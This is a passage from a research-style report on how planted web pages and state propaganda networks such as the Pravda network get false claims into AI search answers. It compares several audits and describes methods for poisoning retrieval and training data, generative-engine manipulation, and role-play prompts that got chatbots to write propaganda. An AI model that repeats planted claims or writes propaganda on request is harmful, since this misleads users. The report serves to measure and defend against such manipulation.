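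Makosiewicz then published an official page denying the rumours, together with three false sources that contradicted it and each other. These were a glossy blog, a Reddit discussion with a supposed insider, and an article on the publishing site Medium that posed as an investigation. When he asked the questions again, Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in about 37% to 39% of their answers, and the ChatGPT models in less than 7%. The Medium article, which debunked some obvious lies before adding new ones, was especially effective. Five of the eight products gave its version of events rather than the official page's.

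The design makes these results hard to interpret. Search Engine Journal objected that the models weren't choosing between truth and lies, because an invented company has no true history. The official page also withheld production figures, so a model could find them only in the false sources. Makosiewicz published the denials and the false sources at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. A round with only the official page would have solved that problem.

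Claude repeated none of the planted claims because it never used the pages. Its exposure rate was zero, so its adoption rate is undefined, and the test cannot show whether it would have resisted the false sources. The same doubt applies to its apparent success with the hot dogs.

*Can a Fake Brand Win in AI Search?*, by Searchless, describes a third test, which Bogdan Babiak published in Search Engine Land in April 2026. The search-marketing company SE Ranking tested an invented brand in a real niche with established competitors, according to The Marketing Tutor's *The Experiment That Proved AI Visibility Search Rewards Availability Over Truth* (2026). The team asked five AI services 825 questions and collected 15,835 answers in the first month, about four per question from each service. All five cited the brand, but 96% of its visibility came from questions that named it.

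Someone has to know the brand's name to ask such a question, and the brand's own pages are the obvious place to find an answer. The other 4% is closer to what a seller wants, which is to appear when someone asks for a recommendation. Both figures depend on the mix of questions. If nearly every test question names the brand, nearly all of the brand's visibility will come from those questions. A tester should report a separate rate for each kind of question.

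Ahrefs, SE Ranking and Searchless sell products or services to people who worry about how they appear in search or AI answers. This gives the companies a reason to publicize striking results, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong.

### How often a planted page fills a data void

All three of these subjects were data voids, at least for questions that named them. Guerra and colleagues studied such voids more systematically. They outlined 90 made-up claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and kept 56 after checking that each was harmless and, in most cases, that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about it. They published one page for each claim. Every page contained "trace markers", invented names or phrases that would reveal the page's influence if they appeared in an answer. The researchers questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited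 and skeptical tones.

A page's content or link appeared in 31% of the combinations of page, assistant and tone. The rate was 42.3% across the 20 pages on an established website and the 21 on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google. This implies that the other 15 of the 56 pages, on new sites that nobody had submitted, hardly ever appeared. Changing the assistant or the tone of the question had no large effect.

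These figures include answers that warned the user about the content, so they are not adoption rates. Only 26.8% of the answers that used a page's content carried a warning, so in about 22% of all combinations the answer used the content without one.

For all but one of their pages about recent news, Guerra and colleagues attached the made-up claim to a harmless event such as an exhibition or a conference. The exception attached a nonsensical claim about a nail company to the heavily reported Epstein files, and it appeared in only 11.1% of its tests. One page is weak evidence, but the result fits what happened when Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title. She published an article that put her first in a later contest, and the AI still named him. Germain thinks his advantage came from the BBC article and several blog posts that had repeated his claim, if only to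 debunk it.

### When other pages compete

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* provides the clearest comparison between subjects with no existing web coverage and subjects with a lot. In April 2026 the researchers published articles on three topics: an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on an already widely discussed subject. They questioned ten AI search services about all three for a week. The percentages below count only answers from the day a service first cited one of the articles.

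| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These percentages overstate the overall effect because they leave out services that never cited the articles and the days before the other services first cited them. Over the whole week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a marker. Of the 176 answers with a citation, 129 were about the invented concept and 16 were about the opinion. The test had only one topic of each type, so other differences between the topics may account for part of this gap.

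The same researchers paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts on five sites, and within an hour one AI service had cited one of them and repeated the markers. Such services can therefore get planted content into AI answers, but the test again used a topic with no existing coverage.

*Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes a second Ahrefs test, which promoted two real things, the company's new conference and its established tracking tool. Ahrefs published 34 promotional pages on five websites, and Makosiewicz analysed 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot between February and May. For one question about conferences, the share of Copilot's answers that named the new event rose from almost zero to 65% in May, while ChatGPT never named it.

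Makosiewicz also looked at combinations of question and assistant where a brand had not appeared during the first six days. After Ahrefs published the pages, the conference appeared in 72 of these, and 82% of the new mentions came in answers that cited one of the pages. A count that starts from zero can only rise, so ordinary variation probably accounts for some of the 72. New mentions can also occur without help from the pages. The established brand appeared in combinations where it had been missing, but only 6% of those new mentions came in answers that cited an Ahrefs page.

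Of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference, 43% didn't mention the conference and instead recommended rival events from the same page. When an assistant retrieved such a page without citing it, 74% of answers didn't mention the conference. The conference also did much better on a question that suited it closely, appearing in 66.4% of answers about the best SEO conferences but only 15.8% of those about the best marketing conferences.

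Other tests of recommendations disagree:

- Deana Burke, a marketer, built a three-page website for an invented deodorant in July 2026. Dataiads reports that she had first asked three assistants what to buy about 8,700 times, and that the leading natural deodorant appeared in 81% of the relevant answers. Three weeks later, ChatGPT was recommending her product.
- Fractl, a marketing agency, found that AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). About half of the suggested brands changed when Fractl asked the same question twice.
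- No Fluff, a new marketing agency, tracked 13,000 answers over 90 days. In *AI Search Visibility Study 2026* (2026), it reports only nine appearances in answers to questions that didn't name it, none of which drew on its own website.
- Authoritas concluded from a test of nine models that invented experts could gain recognition but not recommendations ahead of genuine authorities, as Kalicube reports. Kalicube also sells services in this field.

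The number of pages that answer the exact question may explain part of the disagreement. Deodorant is a crowded market, but Burke's site promised a deodorant "for skin that reacts to everything else", according to it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*. Far fewer pages will answer a question about that than about the best deodorant. A tester should therefore count the reliable pages that answer each question, not the products on the market.

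Controlled live tests are much harder to run on contested health questions, because planting a false claim could hurt someone. Guerra and colleagues rejected an invented medical regimen and ideas that resembled existing stories about vaccine side effects. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from examples that reporters have found. Gizmodo describes how a brand of cannabis gummies got AI to repeat its false claim that its products were "free from side effects". This shows that commercial health claims can reach users, but not how often. Laboratory tests can safely give a model false health pages, but they leave out the live search.

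### Google's rule change

Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. In a similar case, a Google spokesperson told ProPublica that AI Overviews give reliable information for the vast majority of queries, but that uncommon search terms might have no high-quality pages to match. This explanation fits the evidence on data voids, but it does less to explain another of Germain's examples, in which a search for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey produced claims from companies' press releases.

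On 15 May 2026, Google expanded the definition of spam that opens its spam policy. The earlier definition covered content designed to deceive users or manipulate Google's search systems in order to rank highly. The current one also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land (2026), the update applied existing rules rather than adding new ones. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get into its AI answers.

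The policy allows honest GEO. The ferry operator can still make its page on dogs clearer, while the pet-transport firm now risks a penalty for its false article. But the policy covers only Google Search, so a penalty there won't necessarily affect what ChatGPT retrieves.

There is little evidence on whether manipulation has fallen since then. Burke's and Fractl's results came out after the change and show that invented companies could still get recommendations, but neither test repeated an earlier one. The main tests in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* took place in April, before the change. In *The Proof*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive reports that ChatGPT 5.5 has begun to include the names of well-known brands in its search queries. That could make self-published rankings by unknown firms harder to find, but it is one agency's observation and concerns a different company's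 assistant. To test whether manipulation has fallen, someone would have to plant comparable pages before and after the change and ask the same services the same questions each time.

### Planting a harmless test page

A tester can avoid publishing anything by using a mock search service, as *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) did. This is the safest option, but the tester has to publish a page to learn whether a real search service would find it.

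The claim should be one that nobody could act on and that concerns no real person or company. The tester might invent two dances from the 1930s, the Tamber Waltz and the Oskel Reel, each with a made-up composer and an odd number of steps as markers. A coin toss decides which dance gets a page. The other is a control, since any details that assistants give about it must be made up. The control matters because assistants can make errors without false sources, as Perplexity did about Xarumei before any such sources existed.

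Two dances are enough to show that a page can affect answers, but comparing two ways of writing a page requires control pages on the same website that differ only in their subject and the feature being tested. Each page should cover its own invented subject, because two pages about the same dance would compete with each other. The tester should toss a coin to decide which version each subject gets, and use at least a few dozen subjects, since some will attract more citations than others by chance.

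If real pages already cover a subject, the test page should contain only accurate information and include a distinctive phrase as a marker. For example, with the ferry operator's permission, the tester could publish a correct guide to taking dogs on board that calls the open deck "the windy-ears deck". If that phrase turns up in answers, the page has influenced them without misleading anyone. This test measures whether a new page can influence answers on such a subject, but not whether a false claim would displace a true one.

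The tester should put the page on a separate website that they control, so that if Google treats it as an attempt to manipulate its AI answers, any penalty won't affect a site that people rely on. Controlling the site also lets the tester read the server log. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), the researchers planted codes in pages on their own sites and read every request in the log, which let them connect an assistant's behaviour to a particular change. If the log shows no visits from crawlers or assistants, the page has probably not reached the model.

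A visible note saying that the page is a test protects human readers. It may also make the model less likely to repeat the claim, so the tester should put the same note on every page in a comparison.

| Time | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before publication | Ask about both dances and check that no marker appears |
| Day 0 | Publish the page |
| Days 1 to 14 | Ask every question at least twice a day |
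| Days 15 to 42 | Ask every question at least twice a week |
| Day 42 | Delete the page and ask search services to remove their copies |
| From day 43 | Keep asking until the marker has been absent for at least four weeks |

The daily questions at the start matter because services differ in how quickly they first cite a page. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, the first citation took from 24 hours to more than five days. The tester should set a date for removing the page before publishing it, and remove it sooner if strangers start to repeat the claim.

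Half of the questions should name the dance, and the other half should leave the name out, for example by asking about forgotten dances of the 1930s. Leading questions like "Why was the Tamber Waltz so popular?" belong in a separate group. For each answer, the tester records whether the assistant retrieved the page, cited it, repeated a marker as true, or repeated it with a warning.

The effect has three durations worth reporting: the time from publication to the first marker, the time from the first marker to the last, and the time from deletion to the last. A short absence doesn't mean that the effect has ended. In Makosiewicz's second test, assistants cited a page on only about one in three days between its first and last citation. If each day were independent, a whole week without a citation would occur about 6% of the time:

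$$(2/3)^7 \approx 0.06$$

Longer gaps are likely in practice, because some of his pages disappeared for weeks and then returned. The number of answers matters as well as the number of days. If the marker is absent from $n$ independent answers, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which is 5% for 60 answers.

Copies can also keep the claim online after the original is gone. In *GEO Experiment*, Seer Interactive traced a claim about its own staff turnover to one 2018 review that several directories had copied. The phrase appeared 67 times in answers to questions about the agency. Before ending the test, the tester should therefore search the web for the marker and ask the owners of any copies to remove them. The tester should also delay publicity until the measurements are complete, because news coverage of the Tamber Waltz would give assistants new pages to find.

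## Testing for mass publication by state propaganda networks

The pet-transport firm needed only one false article about the ferry, but state propaganda networks publish on a much larger scale. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that promote the Russian government's views, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. In October 2025, a group of academics reported a rate of 5% and blamed a shortage of reliable pages, not manipulation. They had collected the chatbots' answers only seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so changes in the chatbots probably don't explain the gap. Much of it seems to come from how each group built its test.

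### The Pravda network

The Pravda network's sites copy and translate material from Russian state media, Telegram channels and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, NewsGuard counted 150 sites aimed at 49 countries and found that they had spread at least 207 provably false claims. NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), traces the network to 2014. The network's latest version, with a separate site for each country, started with Poland, Germany and France in the summer of 2023. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* describes a burst of new sites in April 2024, before the European Parliament elections, and more between October 2024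 and January 2025.

Output has grown quickly, although estimates differ. Pulse-Z, a European news site, cites figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. But the estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024 works out to nearly 10,000 a day. Many articles are translations of the same stories, so the number of distinct claims is much smaller.

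Other sites also spread the network's material. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to it on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, about half of them in Russian. An assistant could therefore pick up one of the network's claims from Wikipedia without citing a Pravda site.

Some Russian propagandists want to influence AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, cite leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm. The documents describe a plan to create tens of thousands of clone websites, partly in the expectation that their content would shape AI models' answers. They don't show that the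 plan worked.

### Training data or live search

The network's articles could reach an answer because a developer trained a model on them, or because the assistant found them in a live search. Accounts of NewsGuard's audit confuse these routes. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the same result as a case of contaminated training data. The text of an answer can't settle the matter, but other tests can:

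| Test | If the claim came from training | If the claim came from search |
|---|---|---|
| Turn search off | The model still repeats it | The model stops repeating it |
| Choose claims newer than the model's training cutoff | The model can't know them | The assistant can still repeat them |
| Replay the question without the network's pages | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
| Give the model the start of an article, with search off | It may continue the article from memory | It can't continue the article |

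Leading questions complicate all of these tests because they supply the claim themselves. An assistant that accepts the premise of "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" may not have retrieved any page about a monastery.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) used the last test in the table. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without the extra training that makes a chatbot, the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article was about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest of it almost word for word. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, had saved the article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. So a page in the archive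 may never be used to train a model, or may leave no detectable trace in it.

DFRLab couldn't run a useful test on the Pravda network because most of the network's articles are newer than the model's training cutoff of December 2023. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects these articles to skew future models. That is plausible on obscure subjects, but each monthly release of the archive contains about two billion items, and developers filter them before training. A model that can recite an article may still reject its claims, so a tester should ask about the claims directly, with search off.

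There is better evidence that state media in general affect models through training. A 2026 study in *Nature* found that models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, which the study attributes to state control of the media. A co-author reports on the website solomonmg that newer models complete state media phrases from memory much more often than the models in the study did. But state-controlled media have had far longer to spread their phrases than the Pravda network has.

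### Two audits, seven weeks apart

*Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) describes NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*. These percentages match 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450, the total NewsGuard would get if it put each claim to each chatbot in three ways, as it does in its regular audits.

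In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions on 22 April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. The chatbots confirmed a false claim in 21 answers (5%) and cited a Pravda site in 34 (8%).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
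|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Subject matter | 15 false claims spread by the network | 5 questions from NewsGuard, 5 on other obscure claims, 3 on well-known claims |
| Wording | Probably neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral, asking for a yes or no |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Citations of the network | By 7 of 10 chatbots | In 8% of answers |

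The last row shows how much the denominator matters. Alyukov and colleagues could have reported that half of their chatbots, Copilot and Grok, cited the network. If they had left out the three well-known claims, which never led to a Pravda citation, Copilot's rate would have been 35% (28 of 80 answers).

Counting every kind of state-aligned outlet gives even higher figures. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that major AI platforms cited propaganda aligned with America's adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. An assistant may cite a state outlet to show what a government claims, so this figure can't be compared with the share of answers that repeat a falsehood.

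Prompt wording probably accounts for more of the gap. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains NewsGuard's three prompt styles. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes that it is true, and a malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Chatbots gave wrong answers to about 16% of neutral and leading prompts, according to unpublished figures that the German broadcaster DW obtained, apparently from NewsGuard. If the March audit had the same rate for those two styles, about 69% of its malicious prompts must have succeeded to produce the overall figure of 33.55%.

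The scoring also differed. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for mixing answers that endorsed a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and for not publishing its full set of prompts. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*, Sadeghi (2024) counted 181 failures in 570 answers, and 29 of those failures repeated the claim with a caution. Removing those 29 would lower the failure rate from 32% to 27%, so this scoring is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 33% and 5%.

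Alyukov and colleagues were also lenient with ten answers that cited a Pravda site and described "conflicting reports" on the matter, which they did not count as supporting disinformation. Counting these answers would raise their figure from 5% to 7.5%.

Both tests covered few claims, so their figures are less precise than they would be if every answer were independent. NewsGuard collected 30 answers per claim, and Alyukov and colleagues collected 32 per question. If answers on the same claim have a correlation of 0.2, the formula for repeated questions gives each test the precision of about 60 independent answers. The 95% ranges would then be roughly 22% to 45% for NewsGuard and 2% to 14% for Alyukov and colleagues. These ranges don't overlap, so chance differences in the claims each group picked probably can't explain the whole gap.

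### The Armenian test

A test by the Armenian news site CivilNet shows how much the wording of a prompt alone can change the result. Before Armenia's parliamentary election on 7 June 2026, disinformation campaigns had spread false stories about the country. Hovhannisyan and colleagues chose seven of these and wrote a neutral question, a leading question and a role-play instruction for each, such as telling the model to act as a pro-Russian analyst and write an article based on the story. They ran every prompt twice in each of three languages (Armenian, Russian and English) on the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, which produced 504 answers. Two AI models scored the answers, and CivilNet's fact-checkers reviewed the scores.

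| Wording | Answers containing direct propaganda |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.2% |
| Leading | 4.2% |
| Role-play | 53.3% |
| Average of all three | about 22% |

A tester who asked only the neutral questions would report a rate close to that of Alyukov and colleagues, and averaging all three styles would triple it. Role-play prompts measure whether a model will write propaganda on request, which is a real problem, but they don't show what happens to someone who asks an honest question.

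Leading questions led to slightly fewer wrong answers than neutral ones. Hovhannisyan and colleagues suggest that models may recognise an openly false premise more easily. But the difference is about five answers, and one story accounts for 11 of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions.

In that story, world-famous artists had criticised Nikol Pashinyan, Armenia's prime minister. It had circulated in March in fake videos of the rock singers Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth. When Hovhannisyan and colleagues asked whether internationally known artists had criticised him, the chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers. On the other six stories, they gave only one wrong answer to 144 neutral questions. The choice of a single claim can thus change the result of the whole test.

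It is also unclear whether those 11 answers came from the fake videos. Claude named Serj Tankian of the band System of a Down, and Gemini named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. None of them was one of the two singers in the videos, and Hovhannisyan and colleagues found no such criticism by any of them. The models may have invented it, or drawn on pages that the fact-checkers didn't find. The question is also so broad that a single genuine critic would make "yes" correct. To connect the answers to a campaign, a tester would need to see which pages the chatbots retrieved.

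### Whether data voids rule out grooming

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would lead chatbots to cite Pravda in answers to all kinds of questions, while data voids would lead them to cite it only where reliable pages were scarce. The 96 answers to their three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, contained no Pravda citations. All 34 citations appeared in answers to questions about details that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited the network because they found little else.

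But a network that was deliberately trying to reach AI assistants would also succeed first where it had the least competition, so both explanations predict citations confined to obscure subjects. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but they think the Pravda network doesn't, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a reasonable argument about the operators' intentions, but we can't infer from it what the assistants would have answered without the network's pages.

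The evidence also rests on very few cases. The 34 citations came from five questions, and for each of these only one chatbot cited the network. Copilot answered every question eight times, and for three of them it cited a Pravda site every time. Alyukov and colleagues also didn't measure how many reliable pages existed for each question. They wrote some of the obscure questions to closely match particular Pravda articles, which could help a search service find those articles even if reliable pages also existed.

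Most of the false answers had no visible connection to the network. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited a Pravda site. Its false answers could have come from other pages, its training or a guess. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't fully rule out that the chatbots made the answers up, but they consider this unlikely because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Alyukov and colleagues describe grooming as a way of poisoning training data, so an assistant that finds a Pravda page by searching hasn't been groomed in that sense. NewsGuard uses the word whether the propaganda reaches the assistant through training data or search. Sadeghi, NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, agrees in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that chatbots do well on heavily covered events and fail where coverage is thin. She argues that propagandists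 exploit those gaps.

Propaganda networks can also create these voids. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story. Because the pilot was invented, no reliable page about his death could have existed until somebody debunked the story. The false claim created the void, as it did for the invented company Xarumei.

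An assistant may also be unable to read sources that a human reader can. NewsGuard's *Reports* lists a 2024 finding that 67% of top news sites asked AI chatbots not to access them. If the only outlets that debunked a story block an assistant's crawler, the assistant may find only the original false claim.

Later studies mostly support the lower figure for ordinary questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, asked five models questions generated automatically from documented propaganda and news items. They found much less propaganda, and fewer citations of propaganda outlets, than the small audits had suggested. Both were particularly rare in answers to questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

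The subject of a question still affects which sources chatbots cite. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD analysis of four chatbots, found that questions about NATO or peace talks led to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees, according to the Russia-focused outlet Riddle.

### The comparison with ordinary search

These figures don't show whether a user would have done better without AI, but NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* provided a comparison in August 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that had appeared since December 2025, along with its fact-checks. Researchers from NPR and NewsGuard wrote two English questions about each narrative, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one leading ("why did this happen?"), and used no malicious prompts.

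In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and AI summaries from the first three. Yandex rarely produced a summary.

NPR checked whether each AI answer began by answering accurately or challenging the false premise, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, and one that met none was a complete failure. NPR called anything in between "muddled" and counted that as a form of failure too.

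On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. All six, for example, rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The AI summaries did worse, though as a group they still debunked more than half of the claims. Google's AI Overviews debunked the most, followed by DuckDuckGo's summaries and then Bing's, which debunked fewer than half.

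NPR used a narrower definition of failure to compare AI tools with ordinary search. An AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the claim at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search results, while AI summaries failed more often. Chatbots and search engines included state-controlled and state-aligned sites at similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used their sources.

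The definition is generous to search engines, because one sound link among several false ones is enough to pass, even though a user might click on a false one. This makes the chatbots' lead over search engines more convincing than it would be under a strict test, but it makes the AI summaries look worse by comparison. The summaries' results also cover different sets of questions, since AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 queries and Bing's summaries for fewer than 15.

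The test is too small to rank the chatbots. If one of them debunked 75% of 30 claims, its true rate could be from about 57% to 87%, and the range should be wider because the questions come in pairs. The overall figure also doesn't prove that chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's 48% in March 2025, because the claims, chatbots and wording all changed.

Google told NPR it disagreed with the methodology. It said many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the queries were rare and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made similar points and said it continuously fixes flagged answers. Microsoft said its answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources.

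The objection about useful context is partly valid for muddled answers. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, it added that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none, but doubted that one so far down does much good. The objection is weaker for the comparison with search, because that comparison counted only answers that didn't challenge the claim at all.

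Google is probably right that few people type these queries. The test measures how often an assistant fails when someone asks about a foreign falsehood. To estimate how many people these failures mislead, a tester would also need to know how often users ask such questions, which only the companies know.

After NPR contacted the companies, Google said it had already updated some of the answers, and the queries that NPR reported to Microsoft stopped producing a summary. Anyone who now repeats those queries will find fewer failures, even if Bing's summaries handle other falsehoods no better than before. A tester who plans a second round should therefore report only some of the failures and keep the rest private.

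### Reliable pages and fact-checks

NPR also describes a working paper by Wack, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Both conditions matter for the dispute, because if scarcity alone were responsible, flooding the web with questionable pages would make no difference.

NPR adds that Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once included in the training data. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports such a result, based on 2,268 answers from four models about 63 fabrications. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the others. They often used the vocabulary of fact-checks published before their training cutoffs, which suggests that they learned from the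 fact-checks during training.

However, fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which news outlets may also have covered more thoroughly, and that coverage could explain some of the 17-point difference. Overall, the models repeated 3% of the fabrications and left users unable to tell whether another 16% were true. Scoring again affects the result, because the failure rate is 19% if a tester counts the unclear answers and 3% if not.

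DW reports that chatbots are more likely to fail on new falsehoods that are spreading quickly, and do better once they can find fact-checks. A test of live search on the day a story appears will usually produce a higher failure rate than the same test a month later.

### NewsGuard's later audits

NewsGuard has continued to audit chatbots on false claims in the news, including claims with no link to a foreign state, first monthly and then quarterly. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the leading tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), which tested 11 chatbots on ten claims, reported a rate of more than 28%.

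The "near doubling" depends on how one counts refusals. The Decoder reports that chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, after they had gained live search. NewsGuard's "fail rate", which combines false answers with refusals, fell from 49% to 35%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%. Search made the chatbots answer more often, and some of the extra answers were wrong.

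The results also vary from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the fail rate dropped from 40% in June to 25% in July, then rose to 35% in August. With only ten claims per round, one claim that fools every chatbot adds ten percentage points to the fail rate. A trend is hard to establish when rounds use different claims, so testers should reuse some claims from one round to the next.

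The audits of foreign falsehoods show large differences between languages and products. In 2026, NewsGuard found that top chatbots spread pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Mistral's Le Chat repeated about half of the state-sponsored falsehoods about the Iran war. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time when the questions imitated those of typical users, and it cited Russian state-affiliated media every time.

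NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells source ratings, which could help fix the problem it measures, and FAILSafe, a data service that supplies AI companies with debunked claims and the names of propaganda sites. NewsGuard promoted such data as a solution in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025). This is a good reason to want its full prompts and scoring rules, but NewsGuard also took part in the joint test, which had a more reassuring result.

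### An audit that could settle the dispute

To separate the effect of the network from the effect of scarce coverage, a tester has to vary them independently. That requires four groups of false claims:

| Group | Has the network published the claim? | Do reliable pages address it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No |
| D | No | Yes |

Group C consists of claims that the tester invents and keeps private, such as a story about another non-existent pilot. Group D consists of invented claims that existing reliable pages clearly contradict. The claims should match across the groups in subject, date and level of detail. The tester should also write every question in new words, because wording copied from a Pravda article would help the search service find that article.

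If assistants give more false answers in group A than in group C, the network's pages are contributing to those answers. If the rates are the same, the assistants are inventing answers or accepting false premises when they find nothing useful, and the network adds little. A higher rate in A than in B would show that reliable coverage reduces false answers. NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues could both be right, because the network might have a large effect in data voids and none elsewhere. A higher rate in B than in D would be the strongest evidence for NewsGuard's position, since it would show that the network can influence answers even when reliable pages are available.

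Each claim needs a neutral question and a leading question, with the results reported separately. A tester who also wants to know whether models will write propaganda can add role-play prompts as a third category, as in the Estonian test described in *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*. The main figure should exclude the results from these prompts.

The questions should be in at least three languages, including a small one. Sadeghi describes tests in which chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, which have fewer reliable pages. The same claim may therefore belong in group B in English and group A in Finnish, which gives the tester a well-matched pair. The tester must also record the search queries, because an assistant asked a question in Finnish may search in English.

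For every answer, the tester should save the retrieved pages and label them by content, not just by address. After an audit in May 2025, Sadeghi reported that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other propaganda outlets. The labelling can follow *SWARM* (2026), in which people read 2,183 search results in nine languages and recorded whether each supported a propaganda narrative. The tester can also use the method in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the credibility of the sources separately from whether the answer rests on them.

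From these records, the tester can calculate an exposure rate and an adoption rate for each group. If scarce coverage mainly affects what the search returns, exposure will be higher in A than in B. If it mainly affects whether the model accepts the claims it retrieves, adoption will be higher in A. The tester can then rerun the questions that produced false answers, first without the network's pages and then with search off, to see whether the assistant relied on those pages, on its training or on something else.

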